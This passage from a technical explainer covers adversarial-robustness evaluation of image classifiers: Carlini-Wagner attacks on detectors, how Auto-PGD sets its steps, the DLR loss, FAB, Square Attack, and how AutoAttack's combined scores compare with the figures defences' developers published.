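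The second was the randomized detector, which runs the network 30 times with dropout, switching off random parts of it each time, and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this variation as an extra class, as before. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, so it would have seemed fairly effective if they had stopped there. The measure of variation depends on probabilities, so no single c suited it. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and minimised the sum of the logit losses over all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

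Dropout was the only detector that Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it raised the mean distance to 1.1, though people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner found that fooling it was about as hard as making examples that transfer to another network, which requires larger changes than a direct attack. Between ordinary MNIST networks, examples that transferred 98% of the time had a mean L2 distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack.

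### What "C&W" means in current evaluations

In papers from 2025 and 2026, "C&W" refers to at least two different attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses the original form, with κ = 0 and a binary search for c, and reports a mean L2 distance. Other papers keep only the loss and use a fixed L∞ budget. *CARD* (2026) attacks the margin for 20 steps, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs "C&W" for 30 steps. These fixed-budget versions give a robust accuracy, which can't be compared with a mean distance from the original attack.

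A few published results show how much the choice of attack matters on CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with PGD. The first row comes from *D2R* (2025), which used 50 steps of PGD, and the other two from *CARD*, which used 20:

| Network | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *D2R* | 54.88% | 53.91% | 51.69% |
| *CARD*, first network | 51.53% | 50.57% | 48.04% |
| *CARD*, second network | 49.23% | 47.70% | 45.11% |

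The C&W attack lowers accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points more than PGD does, and AutoAttack lowers it by another 2.2 to 2.6 points. A paper that reported only the C&W figure would overstate robust accuracy by at least 2.2 points, and new defences often improve on older ones by less than that. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026), for example, claims gains of 0.44 and 0.58 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

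The library version of the attack can also fail to find an adversarial example at all. Cinà and colleagues ran the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack on five CIFAR-10 models, using default settings except for their limit of 2,000 passes. It succeeded on only 86.2% of images and was among the five worst L∞ attacks in their comparison. They set no limit on the distance, so the attack should nearly always have succeeded, and its failure on the other 14% of images reflects a weakness in the attack, not robustness in the models.

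A poorly tuned attack may also produce an odd ranking of defences. In *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of network, adversarial training was clearly the best CIFAR-10 defence under PGD, with about 54.6% accuracy. Under the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, its accuracy was 31.17%, and several undefended models did about as well. The two attacks measure distance differently, so the defences may really rank differently under each. But when undefended models match adversarially trained ones, it's worth rerunning the attack with more steps and a wider range of c before trusting the result.

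A default run on the classifier alone is even weaker evidence when the defence includes a detector. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tests its detector on CIFAR-10 examples made by attacking ordinary classifiers with FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. This is the zero-knowledge attack from the 2017 study, in which two detectors caught at least 98% of the MNIST examples but failed completely once the attacker took them into account. *GraphRectify* (2026), another detector paper, includes in its final evaluation attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

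## Choosing step size and loss automatically: AutoAttack's gradient attacks

PGD leaves the tester to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice of either can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Testers used to tune both by hand. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) suggests trying different optimisers, losses and step sizes with a single start, then adding as many random starts as computing time allows. The usual first choice is Adam with a step size of 0.1, divided by ten halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through. Two careful testers could follow this advice on the same model and report different robust accuracies.

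To avoid such tuning, Croce and Hein modified PGD to set its step size automatically, calling theresulting attack Auto-PGD (APGD in most tables). They also introduced a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a targeted form of DLR.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

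Each iteration has two parts:

z = P[ x(t) + α · sign(∇loss(x(t), y)) ]
x(t+1) = P[ x(t) + 0.75 · (z − x(t)) + 0.25 · (x(t) − x(t−1)) ]

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The first iteration has no previous move, so it goes straight to z. For an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient, scaled to length 1, instead of along its signs.

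The step size α starts at 2ε, the full width of each pixel value's allowed range. A step that long moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range, wherever it was before, so the attack begins with large jumps across the allowed region.

Auto-PGD can reduce α only at certain checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each interval after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves α if either of these is true:

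1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack didn't halve α there.

The second condition catches cycles in which the loss climbs for several steps, drops back and climbs again. Most of the steps then raise the loss, but the attack makes no progress. Whenever the attack halves α, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves α at all eight checkpoints, α ends at ε/128. With a budget of 8/255, α would fall from 16 pixel levels to a sixteenth of one level.

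The curved classifier from earlier, with margin 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2 + 30δ1² and a budget of 0.24, illustrates the rule. PGD with a fixed step size of 0.1 got stuck at a margin of 0.04. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of α = 0.48. Its first step goes to the corner (0.24, 0.24), where the margin is 1.05, and its third reaches (0.09, 0.24), where the margin is only 0.013. After that, δ2 stays at 0.24 while δ1 swings between about −0.10 and 0.10, overshooting the best value of 0.05 each time.

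At iteration 22, only 11 of the attack's 22 steps have raised the loss, fewer than the required 17, so the attack halves α to 0.24 and goes back to (0.09, 0.24). The smaller steps also overshoot. At iteration 41, only 10 of the last 19 steps have raised the loss, so the attack halves α again, to 0.12, and returns to the same point. Three iterations later it lands near (0.062, 0.24), where the margin is −0.03 and the classifier is wrong.

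Other methods also shrink the step, but on a fixed schedule. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes one that takes α from 2ε to 0 along a cosine curve, whether or not the attack is making progress. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps Auto-PGD's checkpoints and both conditions but replaces the gradient step with a step in a different direction.

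### The number of iterations still matters

The tester sets only the number of iterations, which affects the whole run. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so the attack is still taking its largest steps when a 100-iteration run would have finished. Croce and Hein tried budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained networks. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly but ended higher, so stopping a long run early is worse than planning a short one.

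The number of iterations is worth checking when a paper reports "APGD". AutoAttack uses 100, but Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, defaults to 10 iterations from one start with the cross-entropy loss. With 10 iterations, the code rounds the first interval between step-size checks to two iterations and every later interval to one. The attack therefore has almost no time to explore, and after the first interval it halves the step size α whenever a step fails to raise the loss.

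The library gives each image in a batch its own step size, so a hard image doesn't change the step size for an easy one. It also saves an adversarial example whenever it finds one, so the attack still succeeds if a later step moves the image back into the correct class.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A better step size can't help when the gradient is zero. This is why, in the rescaling experiment described earlier, PGD became effective against a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues only after Croce and Hein divided the model's logits by a constant. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) repeated the test with factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and the accuracy under PGD again changed clearly.

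Croce and Hein also ran Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes on the defence's original logits, all using the cross-entropy loss. All seven attacks left the same accuracy, 78.94%, only slightly below the clean accuracy of 81.30%.

A tester could try several constants on every model, but that would bring back the hand-tuning. The DLR loss does the rescaling itself:

DLR = −margin / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

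For the earlier logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the margin is 2 and the denominator is 5 − 1 = 4, so the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, but it changes the Carlini-Wagner loss, here the negative of the margin, from −2 to −200. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither loss. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong.

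For a sign attack, which ignores the gradient's size, the change from −2 to −200 is mostly harmless. Croce and Hein say only that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the Carlini-Wagner loss too. The denominator has a second effect that matters more in practice, which is to change the direction of the step. These are the rates at which the two losses change as each logit rises, at 5, 3, 1 and 0:

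| | Correct class | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |

DLR gives twice as much weight to raising the runner-up's logit as to lowering the correct class's, and it also rewards lowering the third class's. It therefore favours points where one wrong class has a much higher logit than the other wrong classes. As the runner-up's logit approaches the correct class's, the weight on the third logit shrinks to zero and the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction.

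Because of the extra term, an attack can also waste steps raising DLR without changing the margin. For example, lowering the third logit from 1 to 0.2 raises DLR from −0.5 to −0.42. On the Atzmon defence, which shows why cross-entropy fails, the Carlini-Wagner loss worked better than DLR. The best fixed-step attack reduced accuracy to 40.21% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and to 44.45% with DLR.

### Why DLR needs three classes, and its targeted form four

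A two-class model has no third logit. Using the second-largest instead would make the denominator equal to the size of the margin, so the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and the gradient would be zero. The Torchattacks code looks up the third-largest logit and stops with an error if the model has only two.

Two-class models may need such a loss as much as other models do. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found zero gradients in ordinary, undefended networks that distinguish filled-in ballot bubbles from empty ones. On one of these networks, a ResNet-20, zero gradients affected all 1,000 tested bubbles at the first PGD step. To avoid this problem, the study modifies DLR for two classes and describes the result as an untargeted version of the Carlini-Wagner loss.

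The targeted form of DLR compares the correct class with one chosen class t:

targeted DLR = −(z(y) − z(t)) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

The new denominator is needed because the target may rank third. With the old one, the loss for class 3 in the example would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as the ranking held. With the average, the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and it changes with the image. This form needs at least four classes because it uses the fourth logit.

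### What the automatic step size gains

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 published models trained for L∞ robustness. They ran PGD with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, which makes six versions. Every attack had 100 iterations and five starts. The table shows average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. The fixed-step column is for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often came out strongest of the six:

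| Loss | PGD, fixed step | Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD was at least as strong as all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The average improves by only 0.8 to 1.9 points, and part of that gain comes from the choice of comparison, since the version that wins most often may not have the lowest average. With DLR, PGD with momentum and a step size of 2ε averages 49.47% over the same 43 models, only 0.9 points above Auto-PGD. Two of the 32 results for cross-entropy are ties, one of them on the Atzmon defence, where no attack worked.

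With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did worse than another attack on 11 models. The difference was below 0.1 points on five of them and between 2 and 7 points on the other six, where the best attack was PGD without momentum at the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein think that the defences in these six models distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely doesn't work, and that PGD with enormous steps succeeds because it acts as an "informed random search". Auto-PGD starts with the same step size but reduces it when too few steps raise the loss.

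The results for individual models make a better case for Auto-PGD than the averages do. These are some of the robust accuracies with DLR:

| Defence | Momentum, ε/4 | No momentum, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 46.30% | 48.13% | 46.03% |
| One-step adversarial training, MNIST | 86.87% | 90.40% | 85.39% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10, first network | 53.27% | 38.23% | 40.33% |
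| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10, second network | 48.62% | 35.15% | 36.58% |
| Adversarial interpolation training, CIFAR-10 | 56.61% | 46.72% | 49.40% |

A tester who always used a step size of ε/4 with momentum would have overestimated the third network's robustness by 15 points. Always using 2ε without momentum would have worked well on that network but less well on the first two. Auto-PGD was at most 2.7 points behind the best fixed step on each of the 43 models. Its main benefit is avoiding severe failures without the tester having to know in advance which step size a model needs.

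For L2 distance, Croce and Hein tested only six models. Auto-PGD again gave the best result most often, and the choice of loss made little difference.

### Choosing the loss matters more

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered models' average accuracy under Auto-PGD by 5.5 points, far more than the automatic step size did. Most of this drop comes from a few models on which cross-entropy fails badly. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 85.58% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 0.49% with DLR.

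This still happens to new defences. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) presents ConjMask, a masking method aimed at the cross-entropy gradient. ConjMask strongly resisted standard gradient attacks, but its accuracy under Auto-PGD with DLR was close to zero. Adding a penalty on the logits and a consistency term raised that accuracy from 0.20% to 28.36% on EfficientNet-B0, but only from 13.96% to 15.91% on ViT-Tiny. It also lowered accuracy somewhat under PGD and under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. A repair aimed at one loss may only make that loss less useful to the attacker, so a tester should also test the repaired model with a different kind of attack.

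DLR and the Carlini-Wagner loss give similar results on average, but Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are less severe. On individual models, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack still uses cross-entropy because it is sometimes the strongest of the three losses. One CIFAR-10 network kept 59.86% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 62.03% with DLR. Maximising cross-entropy also lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class. This helps against randomized defences, where an image that only just crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run.

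### One target at a time

At each step, the untargeted DLR loss uses the wrong class with the highest logit, which may not be the easiest class to reach. AutoAttack therefore also runs the targeted form against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

The targeted version was stronger on 35 of the 36 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The difference was typically 1 to 3 percentage points, but one defence's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version was stronger on six of nine models, by at most 1.4 points. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack because it had nine runs per image, while the untargeted attack had five.

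Nine runs are expensive, and recent work suggests that one good run can get close. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, use cross-entropy only for the gradient computed before the main loop, and DLR for every later one. A refined version also spends its first few iterations steering away from the class that ranks tenth. They tested adversarially trained networks with 100 iterations and one start, at ε = 8/255:

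| Auto-PGD with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% | 272 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% | 276 s |
| Refined version | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% | 275 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% | 1,938 s |

The refined version comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack on all three datasets in much less time. Using the losses in the opposite order did worse than DLR alone. All of these networks had ordinary adversarial training, though, so the results don't show whether the shortcut also works on models that mask their gradients.

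Neither the step-size rule nor the loss helps when the gradient is uninformative. One defence in the collection by Croce and Hein makes the classifier discontinuous, so its output can jump after a tiny change to the image. Auto-PGD with DLR reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 31.27%, well below the 52.4% the defence's developers had reported. An attack that uses no gradients reduced it to 20.44%, and a longer run of the same attack, on 500 images, reduced it to 8.0%.

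## Combining four attacks into AutoAttack

AutoAttack includes two other attacks for models on which Auto-PGD's gradients are uninformative. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients.

### FAB: stepping to the boundary and pulling back

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced FAB as a white-box, minimum-norm attack for L1, L2 and L∞ distance. It builds on DeepFool's step to a linear boundary, but it also pulls each result towards the original image and keeps searching after the first misclassification. Each iteration has four steps:

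1. For every wrong class, use the logits and their gradients at the current point to compute the plane that approximates the boundary with that class. Choose the nearest plane.
2. Find the point on this plane closest to the current point, and the point on it closest to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, overshooting the plane by 5% to make a misclassification more likely.
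4. If the classifier is now wrong, save the point if it is the closest success so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original.

In step 3, the point closest to the original gets at most 10% of the weight. It gets less when the current point is already near the plane, because the linear approximation is most accurate there and a large move would lose that accuracy.

On the curved classifier, with margin 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2 + 30δ1², FAB's first step for L2 distance goes to (0.126, 0.168) and its second to (0.057, 0.201). The third reaches (0.046, 0.233), where the classifier is wrong and the change has length 0.237. DeepFool's three steps led to a length of 0.240, and the shortest possible is 0.235. FAB then moves back toward the original, to (0.041, 0.210), and tries to cross the decision boundary again. After its last iteration, it uses three more forward passes to search the straight line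 between its best adversarial example and the original. This search shortens the change at (0.046, 0.233) from 0.237 to 0.236.

FAB also accounts for the limits on pixel values when it computes a step, whereas DeepFool clips the step afterwards. Suppose the second input of the linear classifier, whose margin is 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2, can rise by only 0.1. DeepFool computes the step (0.12, 0.16) and clips it to (0.12, 0.10), which leaves a margin of 0.24. FAB computes the closest point on the plane that respects the limits, which is (0.20, 0.10), where the margin is zero.

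The attack has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because this scales the logit differences and their gradients by the same factor and leaves the planes in place.

Croce and Hein compared FAB with older attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five budgets each. For L2 distance, average robust accuracy was 36.4% under FAB with ten starts, 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 44.9% under PGD with 100 starts. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds and Carlini-Wagner took 3,691. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from one MNIST network that masks its gradients, but FAB still did best on most measures when that network's L1 and L2 results were excluded. On larger photographs, PGD was slightly stronger for L2, with robust accuracy of 31.8% against 33.2% for FAB.

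Step 1 takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. An ImageNet classifier, for example, has 999 wrong ones. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which computes only the plane between the correct class and one chosen class. Any misclassification still counts as a success. In tests by Croce and Hein, nine targeted runs were stronger than five untargeted ones on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, but weaker on eight of nine MNIST models. They chose the targeted version anyway because Square Attack did better than either on MNIST.

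FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, without using ε. AutoAttack counts the result as a success only if the change is no larger than ε.

### Square Attack: random patches

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, one of the simplest optimisation methods. The attack makes a random change, gets the model's scores and computes the margin. It keeps the change if the margin has fallen; otherwise it discards the change and tries another.

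For L∞ distance, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with every colour value raised or lowered by ε at random. Each later query changes one square:

1. Choose a random position for the square.
2. For each of the three colours, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value of that colour in the square.
3. Clip all values to within ε of the original and to [0,1].
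4. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the best so far.

Adding 2ε to a value and then clipping it moves it to the top of its allowed range, wherever it started, and subtracting 2ε moves it to the bottom. The attack therefore changes every value by the full ε, except where the original is too close to 0 or 1.

In AutoAttack, the first squares cover about 80% of the image, or 29 × 29 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, which brings the squares down to 4 × 4. The schedule was designed for 10,000 queries and has two more halvings, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000, before reaching them.

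The attack uses squares because convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, and a change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. If the attack may change 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square fully covers 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 2 × 18 rectangle covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to one covers the most filter positions.

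They then measured how much each choice helped, on 1,000 images and an ordinary ImageNet network, with ε = 0.05. Every version eventually succeeded on every image, but the average number of queries differed:

| Changed area | Random signs | Start | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Stripes | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 |
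| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 |

Grouping the pixels into a square made the largest difference. On another ImageNet network, VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so at least half of the successful attacks needed only the stripes.

For L2 distance, a single limit applies to all the pixel changes combined, so the attack can't change every value by the maximum amount. It picks two windows at random, resets the second to the original pixels and uses the distance this frees for a new pattern in the first. Suppose the changes in two separate windows of a grey image have L2 lengths 0.3 and 0.4. After the second is reset, the change in the first can grow to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 without altering the total.

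Square Attack can succeed where gradients are useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ attacks, using an L2 budget of 2.5. The network's robust accuracy was 36.0% against PGD with 100 random starts and 2.4% against a single run of Square Attack.

Square Attack can also miss adversarial examples that a gradient attack finds easily. With an L∞ budget of 0.24, the curved two-input classifier has an adversarial example at (0.05, 0.24). Square Attack would test only the four corners, where both inputs change by exactly 0.24. The lowest margin there is 1.05, so the attack would fail however many queries it made.

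### The standard recipe and its cost

The standard version of AutoAttack uses these settings for every model. An iteration of Auto-PGD needs one forward and one backward pass, and an iteration of FAB needs two forward passes and one backward. That gives the most an unbroken image can cost, leaving aside a few passes for setting up:

| Attack | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
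| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

Square Attack accounts for just over half of the 9,727 passes. Scionis and colleagues report a lower figure, up to 7,566 passes, perhaps because it includes images that AutoAttack broke early.

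An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Once one attack succeeds, the others can't change the result, so the software runs each attack only on the images that every earlier attack failed on.

How much this saves depends on the model. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests classified 8,969 of 10,000 test images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 6,174 of these unbroken, and targeted DLR reduced this to at most 5,954. Running all four attacks in full on all 8,969 images would take about 87 million passes. Dropping the broken images cuts this by about a third, to at most 59 million. A weak model needs far fewer passes, since few images reach FAB and Square Attack. Each evaluation should therefore take longer as a defence improves.

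### Why four different attacks

Two CIFAR-10 defences from 2020 show what can happen when a tester relies on a single attack. Pang and colleagues trained their network with a new loss in place of the usual cross-entropy. Xiao and colleagues kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which makes the output jump as the image changes. Croce and Hein measured these robust accuracies, at ε = 8/255 for the first defence and 0.031 for the second:

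| Attack | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Developers' own figure | 31.4% | 52.4% |

Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy failed on the first defence mainly because of the scale of the logits. With the original logits, Croce and Hein measured 90.2% accuracy at two different step sizes. After they divided the logits by a million, accuracy fell to 12.9% at the smaller step size and 2.5% at the larger. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling. Judged by the cross-entropy result alone, the network would have seemed one of the most robust ever trained, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

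The second defence reverses the ranking. FAB broke no images, presumably because a plane computed at one point gives little information about a function that jumps a short distance away. Square Attack, which needs only to compare margins, was the strongest of the four. It left an accuracy of 20.44% on its own, and all four together left 18.50%, so a gradient attack succeeded on 194 of the 10,000 test images where Square Attack had failed. The combined figure was still far too high, since the longer run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and ten starts, left only 8.0%.

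Croce and Hein also measured how far each attack fell behind the best attack on the same model. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 percentage points behind, but cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind and FAB up to 59. They put the largest gap for Square Attack at 70 points, but their appendix shows a larger one for a CIFAR-10 model, which had 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted DLR. Withstanding a black-box attack is therefore no better evidence of robustness than withstanding a badly chosen white-box attack.

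The cross-entropy run looks like the weakest of the four attacks, since it didn't give the lowest accuracy on any of the 49 non-random models in the 2020 tests. It is more clearly useful against models that behave randomly.

### Testing models that behave randomly

Some defences add noise to the image or to the network, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The gradient also varies, and an attack that computes it only once may step in a direction determined by the noise. Croce and Hein therefore average 20 gradients at the same point before each Auto-PGD step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

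Suppose raising one pixel value usually increases the loss, but noise gives its gradient the wrong sign in 40% of runs, with the same size each time. A single gradient moves the pixel in the right direction 60% of the time. The average of 20 gradients moves it in the right direction about 76% of the time and in the wrong direction 13% of the time, and is zero the remaining 12% or so. Each step is more reliable but takes 20 times as much computation.

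Croce and Hein also used the untargeted losses, with one run each. They left out FAB because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model can undo the misclassification. They made Square Attack accept a change only if it lowered the average margin over 20 forward passes. To save time, they cut the number of changes it tries from 5,000 to 1,000, which still takes 20,000 forward passes per image.

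They ran nine evaluations on CIFAR-10. The first model is an ensemble of five networks with added noise. ME-Net randomly removes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. JEM can refine the image with a series of random steps, and the number in its name gives how many it takes:

| Model | ε | Developers' figure | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy ensemble | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% | −5.9 |
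| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% | −26.5 |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% | −22.6 |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% | −37.7 |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% | −33.6 |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% | −13.4 |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% | −24.6 |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% | −21.6 |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% | −8.2 |

AutoAttack's figure was lower in every case, and more than 10 points lower in seven. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in all nine evaluations, which is expected because its loss keeps pushing images past the boundary.

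The six JEM evaluations didn't average gradients, so the results are weaker evidence for averaging than they may seem. Randomness has little influence on JEM-0, so Croce and Hein attacked it with the ordinary versions of the attacks and five starts, then reused the same images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. At ε = 8/255, JEM-10's ten random refinement steps raised accuracy from 6.36% to only 9.92%, although the images had not been designed to defeat those steps. JEM's figures in the third column are estimates from results its developers published for other budgets. The two ME-Net evaluations each used 1,000 test images and left out Square Attack.

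Randomness also complicates the scoring. An image that fools a randomized model in one run may not fool it in the next four. Croce and Hein therefore ran the model five times on each adversarial example, took the example that fooled it most often for each image, and averaged the accuracy over the five runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that AutoAttack itself uses a single run to decide whether an image is adversarial. It may therefore keep an example that rarely works and make a randomized model look more robust than it is. Their modified version of the software, *AutoAttackFix*, selects examples differently.

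### Standard, plus and rand

In the AutoAttack software by Croce and Hein, the tester chooses only a distance, a budget and one of three versions. For L∞ and L2 distance, these versions contain:

| Attack | standard | plus | rand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 start | 5 starts | 1 start, 20 gradients per step |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | – | 5 starts | 1 start, 20 gradients per step |
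| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets | 9 targets | – |
| FAB, untargeted | – | 5 starts | – |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets | 9 targets | – |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | – |

The plus version is mainly useful for testing models with few classes more thoroughly, because it includes untargeted FAB, which needs the gradient of every class's logit and becomes slow on datasets with many classes, like ImageNet.

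The rand version needs up to 8,000 passes per image, since each of its two runs has 100 steps, with 20 forward and 20 backward passes per step. It omits Square Attack, which most of the 2020 evaluations of random models included. A paper that reports only the rand result has therefore tested its model with gradient attacks alone, and needs a separate check for gradient masking. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* runs Square Attack separately as such a check, alongside its transfer tests.

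According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, AutoAttack gained a version for L1 distance in March 2021, with Auto-PGD and Square Attack adapted to that distance. In September 2021, it gained automatic checks for models on which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

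## Reading an AutoAttack score

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on 49 published models without random components, 43 trained for L∞ robustness and six for L2. For 48 of the 49, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's developers had published. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in its developers' own test. That test ran a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or about 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack needs at most 1,900 backward passes.

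### Small drops and collapses

The 25 CIFAR-10 models in the main results at ε = 8/255 fall into two groups with nothing in between. Sixteen changed by less than 6 points, and the other nine lost more than 11. Here are some from each group, with the accuracy left by the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in the last column:

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy only |
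| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% | 61.74% |
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 44.75% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 46.19% | 41.47% | 43.66% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | 71.40% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 64.42% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 66.9% | 26.93% | 69.62% |
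| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 8.16% |

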